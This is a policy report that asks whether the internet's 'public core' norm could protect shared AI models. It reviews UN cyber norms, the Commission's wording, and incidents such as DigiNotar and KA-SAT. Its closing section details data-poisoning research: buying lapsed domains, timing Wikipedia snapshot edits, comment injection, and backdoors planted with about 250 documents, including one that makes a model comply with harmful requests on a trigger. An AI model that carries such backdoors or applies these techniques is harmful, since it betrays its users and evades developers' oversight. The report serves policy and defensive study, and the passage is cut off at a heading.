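# Extending the Public-Core-of-the-Internet Norm to Foundation Models and Shared AI Infrastructure

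## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

The public core of the internet is the shared systems that the whole network depends on: routing, naming and numbering, the cryptography that secures traffic and establishes identity, and the cables and other physical media. In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a body of experts from several sectors, asked states and others not to damage the core's general availability or integrity. General availability means that the core works for its users at large, and integrity means that it is unaltered and behaves as expected. The Commission settled on this call at a meeting in Delhi, according to the Internet Society's *Reflections from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*. The proposal examined here would give similar protection to AI systems that many countries share.

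Suppose a university group maintains a public dataset of web text, and a company uses it to train an AI model that hospitals, schools and government offices in fifty countries come to rely on. A foreign state wants to mislead one rival's health ministry, so it slips altered documents into the dataset before the company trains its next version. The company doesn't notice, and the corrupted model reaches all fifty countries. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* describes a similar risk. It explains that developers mix and reuse datasets across military and civilian functions, so interference with a military system can reach civilian systems that were never the target.

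One question is whether widely used civilian models, together with the sites and services that distribute them, could form a protected core like the internet's. Another is whether a ban on states poisoning civilian models would follow. Even if the models did form such a core, the ban would not necessarily follow, because the Commission's norm concerns harm to users at large, and a corruption that stays dormant everywhere except in one ministry might do no general harm. A ban on poisoning could also be added to existing commitments on tampering with digital products, without relying on the idea of a protected core.

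### Norms and law

A norm of responsible state behaviour is a voluntary political commitment about what states should or should not do. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which closed four years of talks on digital security, states agreed that norms reflect the expectations of the international community and allow it to assess what states do. They also agreed that norms do not alter states' rights or binding obligations under international law, and do not seek to prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with that law.

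If the foreign state that poisoned the dataset broke a rule of international law, the injured countries could invoke its legal responsibility and claim reparation. If it breached only a norm, they could name the state publicly, protest and organise a political response, but the norm alone would give them no legal claim. A new norm against poisoning would therefore mark the conduct as irresponsible without making it unlawful, and a state that believed its sabotage was lawful could quote the 2025 wording in its defence.

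Diplomats do not always distinguish between voluntary norms and binding law. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kastelic (2026) traces some of the confusion to 2014–2015, when UN experts gave international law its own agenda item but left the word "rules" in the title of the item on norms. States still disagree about whether the norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful digital acts is legally binding. Israel treats it as a voluntary expectation, while the Netherlands treats it as a legal duty.

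That norm is one of eleven. A UN group of governmental experts agreed them in 2015, and the General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on states to be guided by it. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* gives the full text, lettered A to K. States should:

- cooperate to increase stability (A), and consider all relevant information when an incident occurs (B);
- not knowingly allow wrongful digital acts from their territory (C), and cooperate against crime and terrorism (D);
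- respect human rights and privacy (E);
- not damage critical infrastructure (F), protect their own (G), and answer other states' requests for help (H);
- take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain of digital products (I), and encourage the reporting of vulnerabilities (J);
- not harm other states' computer emergency response teams (K).

The list does not mention AI or the public core by name. F and K come closest to what a protected AI core would need, since each identifies something that a state should not harm. Unlike K, F applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it adds little where that law is disputed or does not address the activity.

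F also depends on what counts as critical infrastructure, which each state decides for itself. One of the fifty countries could designate the shared model as critical while its neighbours did not. Kastelic records that India, the Netherlands and Canada brought the public core of the internet into the UN talks under the heading of critical infrastructure, which is a loose precedent for doing the same with the model.

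### From data to user

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The training data is mostly text and can run to trillions of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Much of it comes from the public internet. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists websites, open databases, government publications, scientific research and Wikipedia as public sources that developers combine with licensed, proprietary and synthetic data.

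A state can interfere at this stage without breaking into anything, by publishing or editing pages and waiting for someone to collect them. Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data so that a model learns errors or hidden behaviour. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* distinguishes general poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output in specific cases. The foreign state in the example would want targeted poisoning, because people would soon notice a model that became worse at everything. It might try to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as the health ministry's name, is present.

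In training, a program has the model repeatedly predict pieces of the data, and after each round it adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. These numbers are called weights, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) defines as the statistical parameters that drive a model's core behaviour. Developers usually then train the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Tampering at this stage requires access, which a state could get by recruiting an employee, breaking in at the developer, or issuing an official order if the developer works inside its borders. The finished weights are a file, and a state harms the model's integrity by changing the original but not by stealing a copy, which leaves the model intact for everyone else.

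Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone may download and run them. People usually get these open-weight models from a model hub, a site where people publish models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face, which according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026) hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose models less than a year old, so a new release can spread widely within months. A state could upload a tampered copy under a familiar-looking name, take over a publisher's account and replace the file, or knock the hub offline. Users could still run the copies they had already downloaded during an outage, but any corrupted copies would also stay on their machines after the hub had deleted its own.

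Other developers keep the weights on servers and sell access. *AI Neutrality* (2026) separates the application users see, such as a chatbot, from the foundation model underneath, and notes that the same companies offer their models to other firms as a service. One model can underlie many products whose users don't know who made it. An attack on the data centre or cloud service could make the model unavailable to all of these products. An intruder in the provider's systems could swap the model or rewrite its standing instructions. A government could also order a provider on its territory to cut off foreign customers, which would harm availability without any intrusion.

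Many products also use retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when it answers a question and the model draws on them as well as on its training. A state can plant pages for the system to find. The resulting false answers may stop once those pages drop out of the search results, whereas poisoned training data keeps its effect until the developer discovers the problem and repairs or replaces the model. Planted pages also don't change any of the AI system's files, so they fit awkwardly under a norm about integrity.

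### How far the proposal has got

No UN, state or Commission text known by December 2026 extends the public core to AI models. The nearest government statement is a single sentence from March 2024, in which South Africa (2024) told the UN working group that it "could support" a new norm against AI-powered cyber operations and "attacks on AI systems". South Africa credited the idea to a consultation with non-governmental participants the week before. Kastelic lists this among states' proposals for new norms, though the delegation's own words are more tentative than the listing suggests. The statement does not limit the norm to civilian or widely shared systems, and it is unclear whether corrupting a dataset before the model exists would count as an attack on an AI system.

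None of the proposals in the list won consensus, and others that bear on AI differ in their aims. Bangladesh wanted states to ensure that AI built on their territory is transparent, accountable and unbiased. This would place a duty on the country where the developer works but would not address sabotage from abroad. Another entry urges states to avoid creating monocultures in digital products, because these increase systemic vulnerability. That proposal is in tension with a protected core, since it would reduce common dependence on a few systems rather than accept the dependence and try to shield those systems.

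States did agree to weaker language in the 2025 report to the UN General Assembly. In the chapter on threats, they underscored the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and the data used to train them, and expressed concern about malicious activity that affects the general availability or integrity of the internet. Both passages are part of a list of dangers and contain no call for states to refrain from anything. In the chapter on norms, states reaffirmed that they could develop additional norms over time and noted that several proposals were still under discussion.

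Those discussions passed in 2026 to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum. In its statement on threats at the first substantive session that July, the EU (2026) treated AI as an attacker's tool. It warned that new models exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that have no fix yet, almost as soon as someone discovers them. It did not discuss protecting the models themselves. Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT security* came closer to that subject. The digital rights group asked for specific recognition that AI tools have glaring security weaknesses, with grave consequences for the confidentiality of data, the integrity of information and the availability of systems. Such recognition would not commit states to refrain from exploiting those weaknesses.

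The Paris Peace Forum, which convenes governments, companies and civil society, published a fuller attempt to carry cyber policy over to AI in February 2025. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, drew on five expert workshops and a survey of 50 respondents, most of them from Europe and North America. They argue that cyber policy is a better guide than aviation, chemical or nuclear governance because it shares AI's pace of innovation and some of its underlying structure. They are frank about its record, which includes slow negotiations, voluntary norms without enforcement, and great difficulty in tracing attacks to their source. New agreements are costly, so they propose a five-step test before anyone drafts one:

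1. Check whether the risk falls within the scope of an existing framework.
2. Judge how well existing measures cover it.
3. Identify the gaps and ask whether adaptation could close them.
4. Weigh the cost of adapting a framework against that of creating one.
5. Decide, and plan the implementation.

Their subject, however, is hostile use of AI, chiefly for cyberattacks. They do not cover hostile action against AI systems or mention the public core. As its title indicates, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) also concerns harm that starts with civilian AI, through misuse, accident or wider effects on society.

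The five-step test can still be applied to the poisoned dataset. Norm F would cover the case if a victim had designated the model as critical infrastructure and the act was already unlawful. Norm I would cover part of it, since states should seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in digital products, a phrase that describes a backdoor fairly well. That leaves the case of a model that no country has designated, corrupted by means that no law clearly forbids. Rice and Lindsey Curtet would presumably try a broader reading of the existing norms before writing a new one. But they prefer adaptation partly because they judged that AI had not yet changed the basic nature of cyber threats. That judgement was about AI as a weapon, so it is a poor guide to cases where AI is the target.

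The remaining precedents are analogies. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) uses the layers of internet governance to analyze a fragmented field, but proposes no restraint on attackers. ICT4Peace (2026) draws on banking, where states kept control of their own banks after the 2008 crisis but agreed that those whose failure would endanger the global system must meet shared standards, including extra capital. Like a public core, this approach singles out a small tier on which everyone depends. However, it places duties on the banks in that tier, while the Commission's norm restrains those who might attack the core from outside.

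Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* summarises a workshop where participants raised a difficulty with applying internet principles to AI. The internet was built to be open, decentralised and interoperable, whereas large language models are centralised, opaque, proprietary and controlled by a handful of companies. A commercial model with rivals is a less obvious candidate for common protection than the single naming system that every internet user shares. This objection applies less to open-weight models and hubs because anyone may download the files, but the weights remain hard to interpret and few organisations can afford to train the largest models.

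## The norm protecting the public core of the internet

The idea of a public core began in March 2015, when the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent advisory body, gave the Dutch foreign minister a report on internet governance. The next month Broeders (2015), who wrote the report, made the case in English. *The public core of the internet* argues that the internet's main protocols and infrastructure are a global public good, which benefits everyone while it works and harms everyone if someone corrupts it. Protocols are the shared rules that let separate networks exchange data. They include TCP/IP, which governs how computers package and address data, the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a website's name into a numerical address, and the rules by which networks choose routes for traffic.

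Broeders worried mainly about governments. Intelligence agencies were corrupting technical standards, building back doors into commercial products and stockpiling unpatched flaws. Other officials used DNS and routing to censor, to enforce copyright or to separate a national internet from the rest. Each of these policies served one state's interests at the expense of all users. Broeders proposed a norm that would make the main protocols a neutral zone, where governments would not be allowed to interfere for national ends. In its official summary of *The public core of the internet* (2015), the Council put this norm first among three priorities for Dutch diplomacy, followed by distinguishing between kinds of security and bringing more parties into the talks.

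At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 states, including Russia and China, voted for telecommunications rules that would have increased state influence over the internet. Another 55, including the United States and the EU's members, did not sign. A norm that only the second group supported would achieve little, so Broeders wanted to win over the states that had not yet taken a firm position.

The Netherlands wrote the idea into its cyber strategy in 2017, the year the Commission started work. Two think tanks, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute, initiated the Commission. Its 28 members came from 16 countries, among them the United States, Russia and China, and included former ministers, network engineers and academics. They could not commit any government. They issued their first norm that November in the *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017),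 defined the core in May 2018, and published a final report in November 2019.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The final version appears in the Commission's *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019). Under it, states and non-state actors should not carry out, or knowingly allow, anything that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of the core. A closing phrase links this damage to the stability of cyberspace.

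The norm's phrase "state and non-state actors" goes further than the eleven UN norms, which address only states. The Commission had companies in mind rather than criminals, whom it did not expect to influence. Some people want to let victims of hacking "hack back" at intruders, but if an attacker had routed the attack through a hospital's computers, the counterattack would hit the hospital.

The Commission used "should" in this norm and the stronger "must not" in its norm on election systems. The phrase "neither conduct nor knowingly allow" covers a government that orders the damage and one that knows a group on its territory is causing it but does not stop it.

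The word "intentionally" excludes accidents, even large ones. *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* (Broeders, 2021) describes how Pakistan ordered a block on YouTube in 2008. The routing change spread abroad and made the site unreachable across the internet. Pakistan intended the block but presumably not the global outage. The norm requires the damage itself to be intentional, so Pakistan would not have breached it. The Commission did not settle whether the norm covers a state that could foresee wide damage but did not want it.

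"Substantially" sets a threshold without giving a number. Broeders reads the two adverbs as a response to the fact that many states let their armed forces and intelligence agencies use the core's systems for operations, even if they would not approve of substantial damage to them. The resulting norm is much weaker than the neutral zone proposed in 2015.

The Commission's norm covers availability and integrity but leaves out confidentiality, the third classic aim of information security, which Broeders's 2015 brief included. A state that copies passing traffic therefore does not breach the norm, provided the systems keep working and nobody alters them.

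In 2019 the Commission defined "general availability" to mean that the conduct has "a substantial impact on the general population". It accepted that states could support the norm and still carry out operations of more limited purpose and scope. It did not define "integrity", and it is unclear whether "general" also applies to that word. If it doesn't, secretly altering part of the core to deceive one target could be a breach. This stricter reading has some support in the commentary on the Commission's separate norm against tampering, where the Commission tolerates tampering with a few targeted devices unless this happens "within the basic infrastructure of the public core itself". On the stricter reading, the backdoor aimed at one health ministry could be a breach if the model belonged to the core.

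The closing phrase about stability describes a result and adds no further test. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Advancing cyberstability* (2019), the commissioner Christopher Painter described stability as a state in which everyone can be reasonably confident of using cyberspace safely and securely.

The main change from 2017 is that the 2019 text omits the opening clause, "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations", which assured states that they kept their legal rights, such as self-defence. The text sounds firmer without the clause, but the practical difference is small because a voluntary norm leaves those rights intact.

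### What counts as the core

The Commission left the choice of what to protect to a working group led by Bill Woodcock, a commissioner and network engineer. The group ran a survey, and Woodcock asked for as many responses as possible on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators. The respondents were therefore self-selected, and they rated their own expertise.

They scored each kind of infrastructure from zero, "unworthy of special protection", to ten, "essential to include in the protected class". The Commission's *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018) reports that every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01. The slides in the *Report of the GCSC Critical Infrastructure Assessment Working Group* (2017) cover 17 traditional sectors, such as water and aviation, and 11 kinds of internet infrastructure. The summary chart for the internet group starts with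 routing, DNS, certificates and cables, which became the four parts of the definition, and ends with cloud services.

| Part of the core | What it does | Some of the Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Packet routing and forwarding | Moves data between networks | Internet exchange points, core routers of major networks, routing protocols |
| Naming and numbering systems | Matches names to addresses and keeps addresses unique | Domain name registries, widely used public DNS resolvers |
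| Cryptographic mechanisms of security and identity | Secures transactions and confirms who is at the other end | Certificate authorities, cryptographic keys, password managers |
| Physical transmission media | Carries the signals | Land and undersea cables, landing stations |

If nothing scores below six, the scores alone cannot show where protection should stop. One respondent could think of no sector that did not critically need protection, and another warned that "everything risks being considered critical by someone". A third argued that classing non-critical services with water and sewage treatment would devalue the protection of those two. The Commission made a judgement when it stopped at four parts, and anyone proposing an AI core would have to make a similar one.

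A privately owned service can be part of the core. Companies such as Google and Cloudflare run some of the most popular public DNS resolvers, which look up addresses for anyone who asks. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, are often businesses. Password managers are mostly commercial products. One respondent objected to including them because the decent ones usually keep a copy of the passwords on the user's device, so an attack on their servers would be inconvenient but manageable. The Commission included them anyway. By that standard, company ownership alone would not exclude a model from a protected core.

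The definition includes cables that serve regions or populations but excludes those that serve "the customers of individual companies". This is hard to reconcile with its inclusion of password managers, each of which serves one company's customers. Perhaps the best way to resolve this is to ask whether a service is open to the public. An open-weight model that anyone may download would meet this test, but a model that a bank commissions for its own account holders would not. A commercial chatbot with hundreds of millions of users resembles password managers in some ways and the excluded cables in others.

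The Commission also wrote that "this definition may be broadened in the future", and its 2019 final report broadened it by adding wireless networks, data centres and software. The entry on software covers the source code, development processes and update systems of software used in the core "and by large portions of the Internet-using public". The survey's examples of such software included operating systems and web browsers, so the category extends well beyond specialist network tools and might already include a widely used foundation model.

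That argument has weaknesses. A model's weights are not source code, although a developer's training process could count as a development process. In 2021 the Commission also again described the core as four broad elements, citing its 2018 definition. It can no longer resolve the discrepancy because its secretariat closed after a last series of papers in December 2021, according to the Hague Centre's page on the *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*. Any further broadening will have to come from states or a new group.

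Broeders limits the core to the internet's logical and physical infrastructure and excludes the content that travels over it. One survey respondent suggested that fake news might be an attack on the "integrity of the information infrastructure", but conceded that it might not strictly be a flaw in the infrastructure. AI makes the distinction harder to maintain, because a false web page is no longer only content once a developer trains a model on it.

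### Uptake, and the dispute over who governs the core

France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. Its signatories commit to working together to prevent intentional and substantial damage to the public core, in words almost identical to the Commission's. Broeders reports that 78 states and nearly a thousand companies and civil society organisations had signed by early 2021. The United States joined later that year, while Russia and China stayed out. According to *Meeting with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, a briefing for governments at ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, the Paris text includes five of the Commission's eight norms.

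The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 states that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, should support the security of the public core. In CircleID's *Advancing Cyberstability*, the commissioner Wolfgang Kleinwächter presented the Act as a legally binding instrument that had taken up the norm. The Act is binding, but this provision gives ENISA a supporting role and does not prohibit attacks on the core.

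UN negotiators kept the idea of protecting the public core but dropped the term. In 2020 an early draft from the open-ended working group, which was open to all member states, called for protecting the "public core". China objected to concepts that lacked global consensus, citing this one as an example. The United Kingdom fully supported protecting the internet's general availability but was uneasy about the idea that the internet has a public core. The United States, Japan and Estonia questioned related language about infrastructure that spans borders. The Netherlands and Germany wanted the Commission's text to serve as guidance for norm F, the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

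The working group's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* (2021) lists activity that affects "the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as a growing concern. In its chapter on norms, states agree on the need to protect critical infrastructure, "along with endeavouring to ensure" the internet's general availability and integrity. A smaller UN Group of Governmental Experts finished a report in May 2021, which aimed to add a "layer of understanding" to the earlier norms. The organisers of the Internet Governance Forum session *Protecting the public core* (2021) described the outcome of both processes as an enhanced interpretation of the norm on critical infrastructure.

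When states treat the public core as part of norm F, they protect it only from acts that international law already prohibits. The Commission's norm does not have this condition.

The Commission took a more optimistic view in its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021), writing that both UN reports had called on states to abstain from activities that could interfere with the internet's general availability and integrity. The phrase "endeavouring to ensure" is weaker than that. The Commission also noted that 18 of the 49 state comments on the 2020 draft referred to the public core directly or indirectly. These references show that states were paying attention to the idea, but not necessarily that they supported it, and China's was an objection.

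The statement was meant mainly to answer a paper that Russia had submitted on 9 September 2021 to a working group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. In the paper, Russia warned of militarisation and of cybercriminals attacking the global infrastructure, and concluded that states must act as "guarantors of the stability and integrity of the Internet's public core". Russia was using a term designed to restrain governments to argue that governments should be in charge.

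The Commission replied two weeks later that its norm concerned governance "on" the internet (how people behave there), not governance "of" the internet (who runs it). Non-governmental bodies such as ICANN and the regional address registries already looked after most of the core's functions, and the norm did not imply that they did so badly. The danger came mainly from states and their affiliates, so giving states more control would not address it.

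The reply is persuasive about what the Commission meant, but others could still use the phrase differently. The idea of a protected AI core would be open to the same reinterpretation, perhaps more so. Governments already have reasons to supervise AI developers, and labeling certain models a public resource would give them another.

### Has the norm restrained anyone?

In its 2021 statement, the Commission cited four incidents to show where the threat comes from. It linked three of them to states or their affiliates.

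In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of these, a certificate for Google, to read the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The attack damaged the integrity of the core's identity system, but its apparent aim was to spy on one country's internet users. Wider harm followed when browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, which disrupted Dutch government websites that relied on them, and the company went bankrupt. If the norm had existed, the attacker could have argued that this damage was neither intended nor general.

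Security researchers exposed DNSpionage in November 2018, a year after the Commission's call. The attackers changed DNS records so that traffic for government bodies in Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates passed through their own servers, where they could collect passwords. Between December 2018 and January 2019, attackers used similar methods against Netnod, a Swedish organisation that operates one of the internet's thirteen root name servers, which sit at the top of the DNS. Netnod believed that the intruders wanted login details for services in other countries. Kleinwächter called Sea Turtle, the campaign behind such attacks, a wake-up call. Both operations altered DNS records without stopping the system from working for users at large. They breach the norm only if the word "general" in its text does not apply to integrity.

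Dyn provided DNS services to many popular websites. In October 2016 a botnet of hijacked household devices flooded it with traffic, causing severe disruption in the United States and affecting parts of Europe. The harm was brief but clearly general. The Commission thought cybercrime was the likely cause but allowed that it might have been vandalism, since nobody seems to have profited. The norm covers non-state actors, but people who assemble botnets for fun are unlikely to take it into account.

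The strongest case that a state has breached the norm dates from 24 February 2022. As Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Customers in several European countries lost their connections, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia. The 2019 definition covers wireless communications that serve the public, and the attack was deliberate and substantial. Russia's defenders could reply that the target was Ukraine's military communications, and that KA-SAT served only one company's customers. The EU's condemnation cited what UN members expect of responsible states and did not mention the public core.

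The definition clearly covers undersea cables, but it is often impossible to establish whether damage to them was intentional. In November 2024 two cables in the Baltic broke within about a day of each other. Suspicion fell on a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, but Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether its crew had dragged the anchor on purpose. That December the tanker *Eagle S*, carrying Russian oil, damaged a power cable and several telecommunications cables off Finland. Finland charged three of the ship's officers, who denied intent, and in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction. On 31 December 2025 Finnish police seized another ship, the *Fitburg*, over damage to a cable between Finland and Estonia. In June 2025 a court in Taiwan jailed the Chinese captain of the *Hong Tai 58* for intentionally cutting a cable to the Penghu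 islands, but it did not establish that a government had ordered him to do so.

Governments also cut off their own populations. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI cites an estimate that intentional internet shutdowns affected 486 million people in 2021, 80 per cent more than the year before. In January 2026 Iran disconnected most of its people during nationwide protests. Such a shutdown is intentional and substantially affects a general population, so it arguably fits the Commission's definition. Governments that order shutdowns tend to regard them as a domestic matter.

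On the public record, the norm has changed diplomatic texts more than conduct. No government is publicly known to have called off an operation because of it, though it may have influenced decisions that remain secret. No one has taken down DNS or routing worldwide, but that is weak evidence of restraint, because it hadn't happened before 2017 either and a state that broke these systems would suffer from the outage too.

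### Criticisms and replies

One survey respondent called the exercise "a gigantic waste of effort" and compared it to a sign asking burglars to stay away, arguing that hostile states would ignore the norm and defenders should spend their time on security. The Commission partly agreed, writing that without consequences for violators, norms become "little more than words on paper". But it argued that wide acceptance gives victims a firmer basis for naming violators and responding together. That is sensible, though it depends on victims invoking the norm, and the EU did not invoke it after the KA-SAT attack.

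Some governments object on sovereignty grounds. Cables and exchange points sit on a state's territory, so calling them a global public good may seem to weaken that state's claim to them. In the UN talks, Estonia pointed out that most critical information infrastructure lies within national jurisdictions, and Japan feared that vague new categories would lead states to undervalue their own. Broeders replies that protocols have no territory in any real sense, and that interference on one state's soil easily spreads to others. Pakistan's YouTube block supports the second point. The sovereignty objection may be stronger for AI, since a company in one country usually develops and controls a commercial model.

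Other states fear that they would give up an option while their rivals kept it. Broeders accepts that this fear cannot be dismissed entirely, but argues that leaving the core unprotected also threatens national security. This argument is more persuasive for states that rely more on the core. Almost every state relies on the same internet core, but a country that uses mostly its own AI models could attack a rival's with less fear of harming itself.

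The definition is also open-ended. It relies on long lists that the Commission described as incomplete, and a state cannot always tell from them whether an operation is permissible. The Commission defended this as a compromise between an overly precise norm, which would leave gaps and struggle to win consensus, and an overly vague one, which would give no guidance. The 2019 additions probably upset that balance, because a core that includes data centres in general and software used by much of the public is no longer a small set of systems on which everything else depends.

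### Five questions for the AI cases

The Commission did not publish a test for whether an act breaches the norm. The five questions below are this report's reading of the norm's wording, and another reader could reasonably divide it into different questions.

1. Is the system public? This depends on who may use it and who relies on it, and ownership does not decide the matter. A company's resolver can qualify, and a cable for one company's customers cannot.
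2. Does the act harm the system's availability or integrity? Theft and eavesdropping do not count unless they also disable or alter something.
3. Is the harm general? It has to reach users at large. If an act alters a shared system but affects only one target, the answer is disputed, because the Commission did not make clear whether "general" applies to integrity.
4. Is the harm substantial? This concerns how serious the harm is and how long it lasts. An attack may reach millions of people and merely inconvenience them.
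5. Is the harm intended? On a strict reading the actor must want the damage itself. A looser reading would also include damage that the actor could foresee and chose to accept.

The Commission combined the third and fourth questions when it defined general availability by its "substantial impact on the general population". They need separate answers for AI, because a poisoned model might give millions of people slightly worse answers or cause a death at a single hospital.

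The questions omit who carried out the act because the norm applies to both states and private actors. They also omit the duty not to "knowingly allow" damage, which is relevant only when the harm itself qualifies and a government knew of it.

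## Experiments on poisoning web-scale training data

Since 2023, researchers have been running experiments on the partly empirical question of whether a state could do general and substantial damage to civilian AI models through their training data. The results suggest that one actor with modest resources could plant a narrow hidden behaviour in a model, but nobody has yet shown that such an actor could make widely used models worse for everyone.

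### Getting altered material into a dataset

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain name on the list has lapsed, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that, for $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. The researchers bought several lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and served error messages instead of pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered.

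Even smaller shares had an effect. When the team trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, the model misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60 per cent of the time. Wikipedia had a different weakness, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there after the live page is corrected.

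These figures are now out of date because six of the ten datasets have adopted checks that let users confirm a file has not changed. The team also looked for signs that someone had already used the lapsed-domain method and found none, as the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

Developers of language models discard most of the web text they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in website comments would get through. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give a 0.13 per cent chance of success per page, so getting 250 poisoned documents into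 the final dataset would take attempts on nearly 200,000 pages. The team used saved copies of pages rather than live sites, whose spam defences might lower the chance of success. None of the text planted in automated advertisements got through.

By 2026 people were feeding crawlers bad data on purpose. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools built by opponents of AI. Some trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which many developers train, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the first half of 2026. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one such page, from an earlier crawl. One page is a trivial amount, and they did not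 train a model to test its effect. But if hobbyists can get bad data into a training dataset, a state presumably can too.

### The 250-document result

The best-known experiment is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a joint team from Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre). For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

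The documents taught the models a simple backdoor, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded writing. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

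Larger models had also been trained on more clean text, so the team trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount to separate the two factors. The outcome still depended on the number of poisoned documents. The team ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in all. The researchers then trained a partly trained open model, Pythia, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. A similar but incorrect trigger rarely caused the switch. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller sets of examples. When they taught a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

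The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

That is about one token in 620,000. The backdoor also worked in the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens. The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of those tokens, a share about 22 times larger.

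### Why a fixed number matters

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1 per cent would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, and the number would rise with the size of the dataset. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. For that model, 0.1 per cent would be more than 12 million documents. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would account for one token in 49 million. Souly and colleagues did not test any dataset close to that size.

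If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, developers cannot rely on clean data to dilute them, and they need much better filters. A filter that catches 99 per cent of 155,000 poisoned documents would defeat an attack that needed 0.1 per cent of the data, but it would leave 1,550 documents, six times as many as the gibberish backdoor required. The result also affects how to read the norm, because the share of a dataset that someone has altered is a poor guide to whether the damage is substantial.

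Anthropic argues in its account of the study that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty was already getting material into the training data. Anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could also make that page longer. This is a fair point about ordinary attackers, but a state has more ways to get material into the data.

Later work only partly supports the idea of a fixed number. In the fine-tuning experiments of *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples, designed to make a model reveal private data, remained about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. In those of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the effect of 1,500 poisoned examples held up among as many as 400,000 clean ones, but the effect of 500 weakened as clean data increased. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training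 Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning varies with its size and with how far training has progressed. It is safer to treat 250 as a rough figure for one simple behaviour than as a constant.

### Persistence through later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Two 2026 studies tested this on smaller models and found opposite effects of model size.

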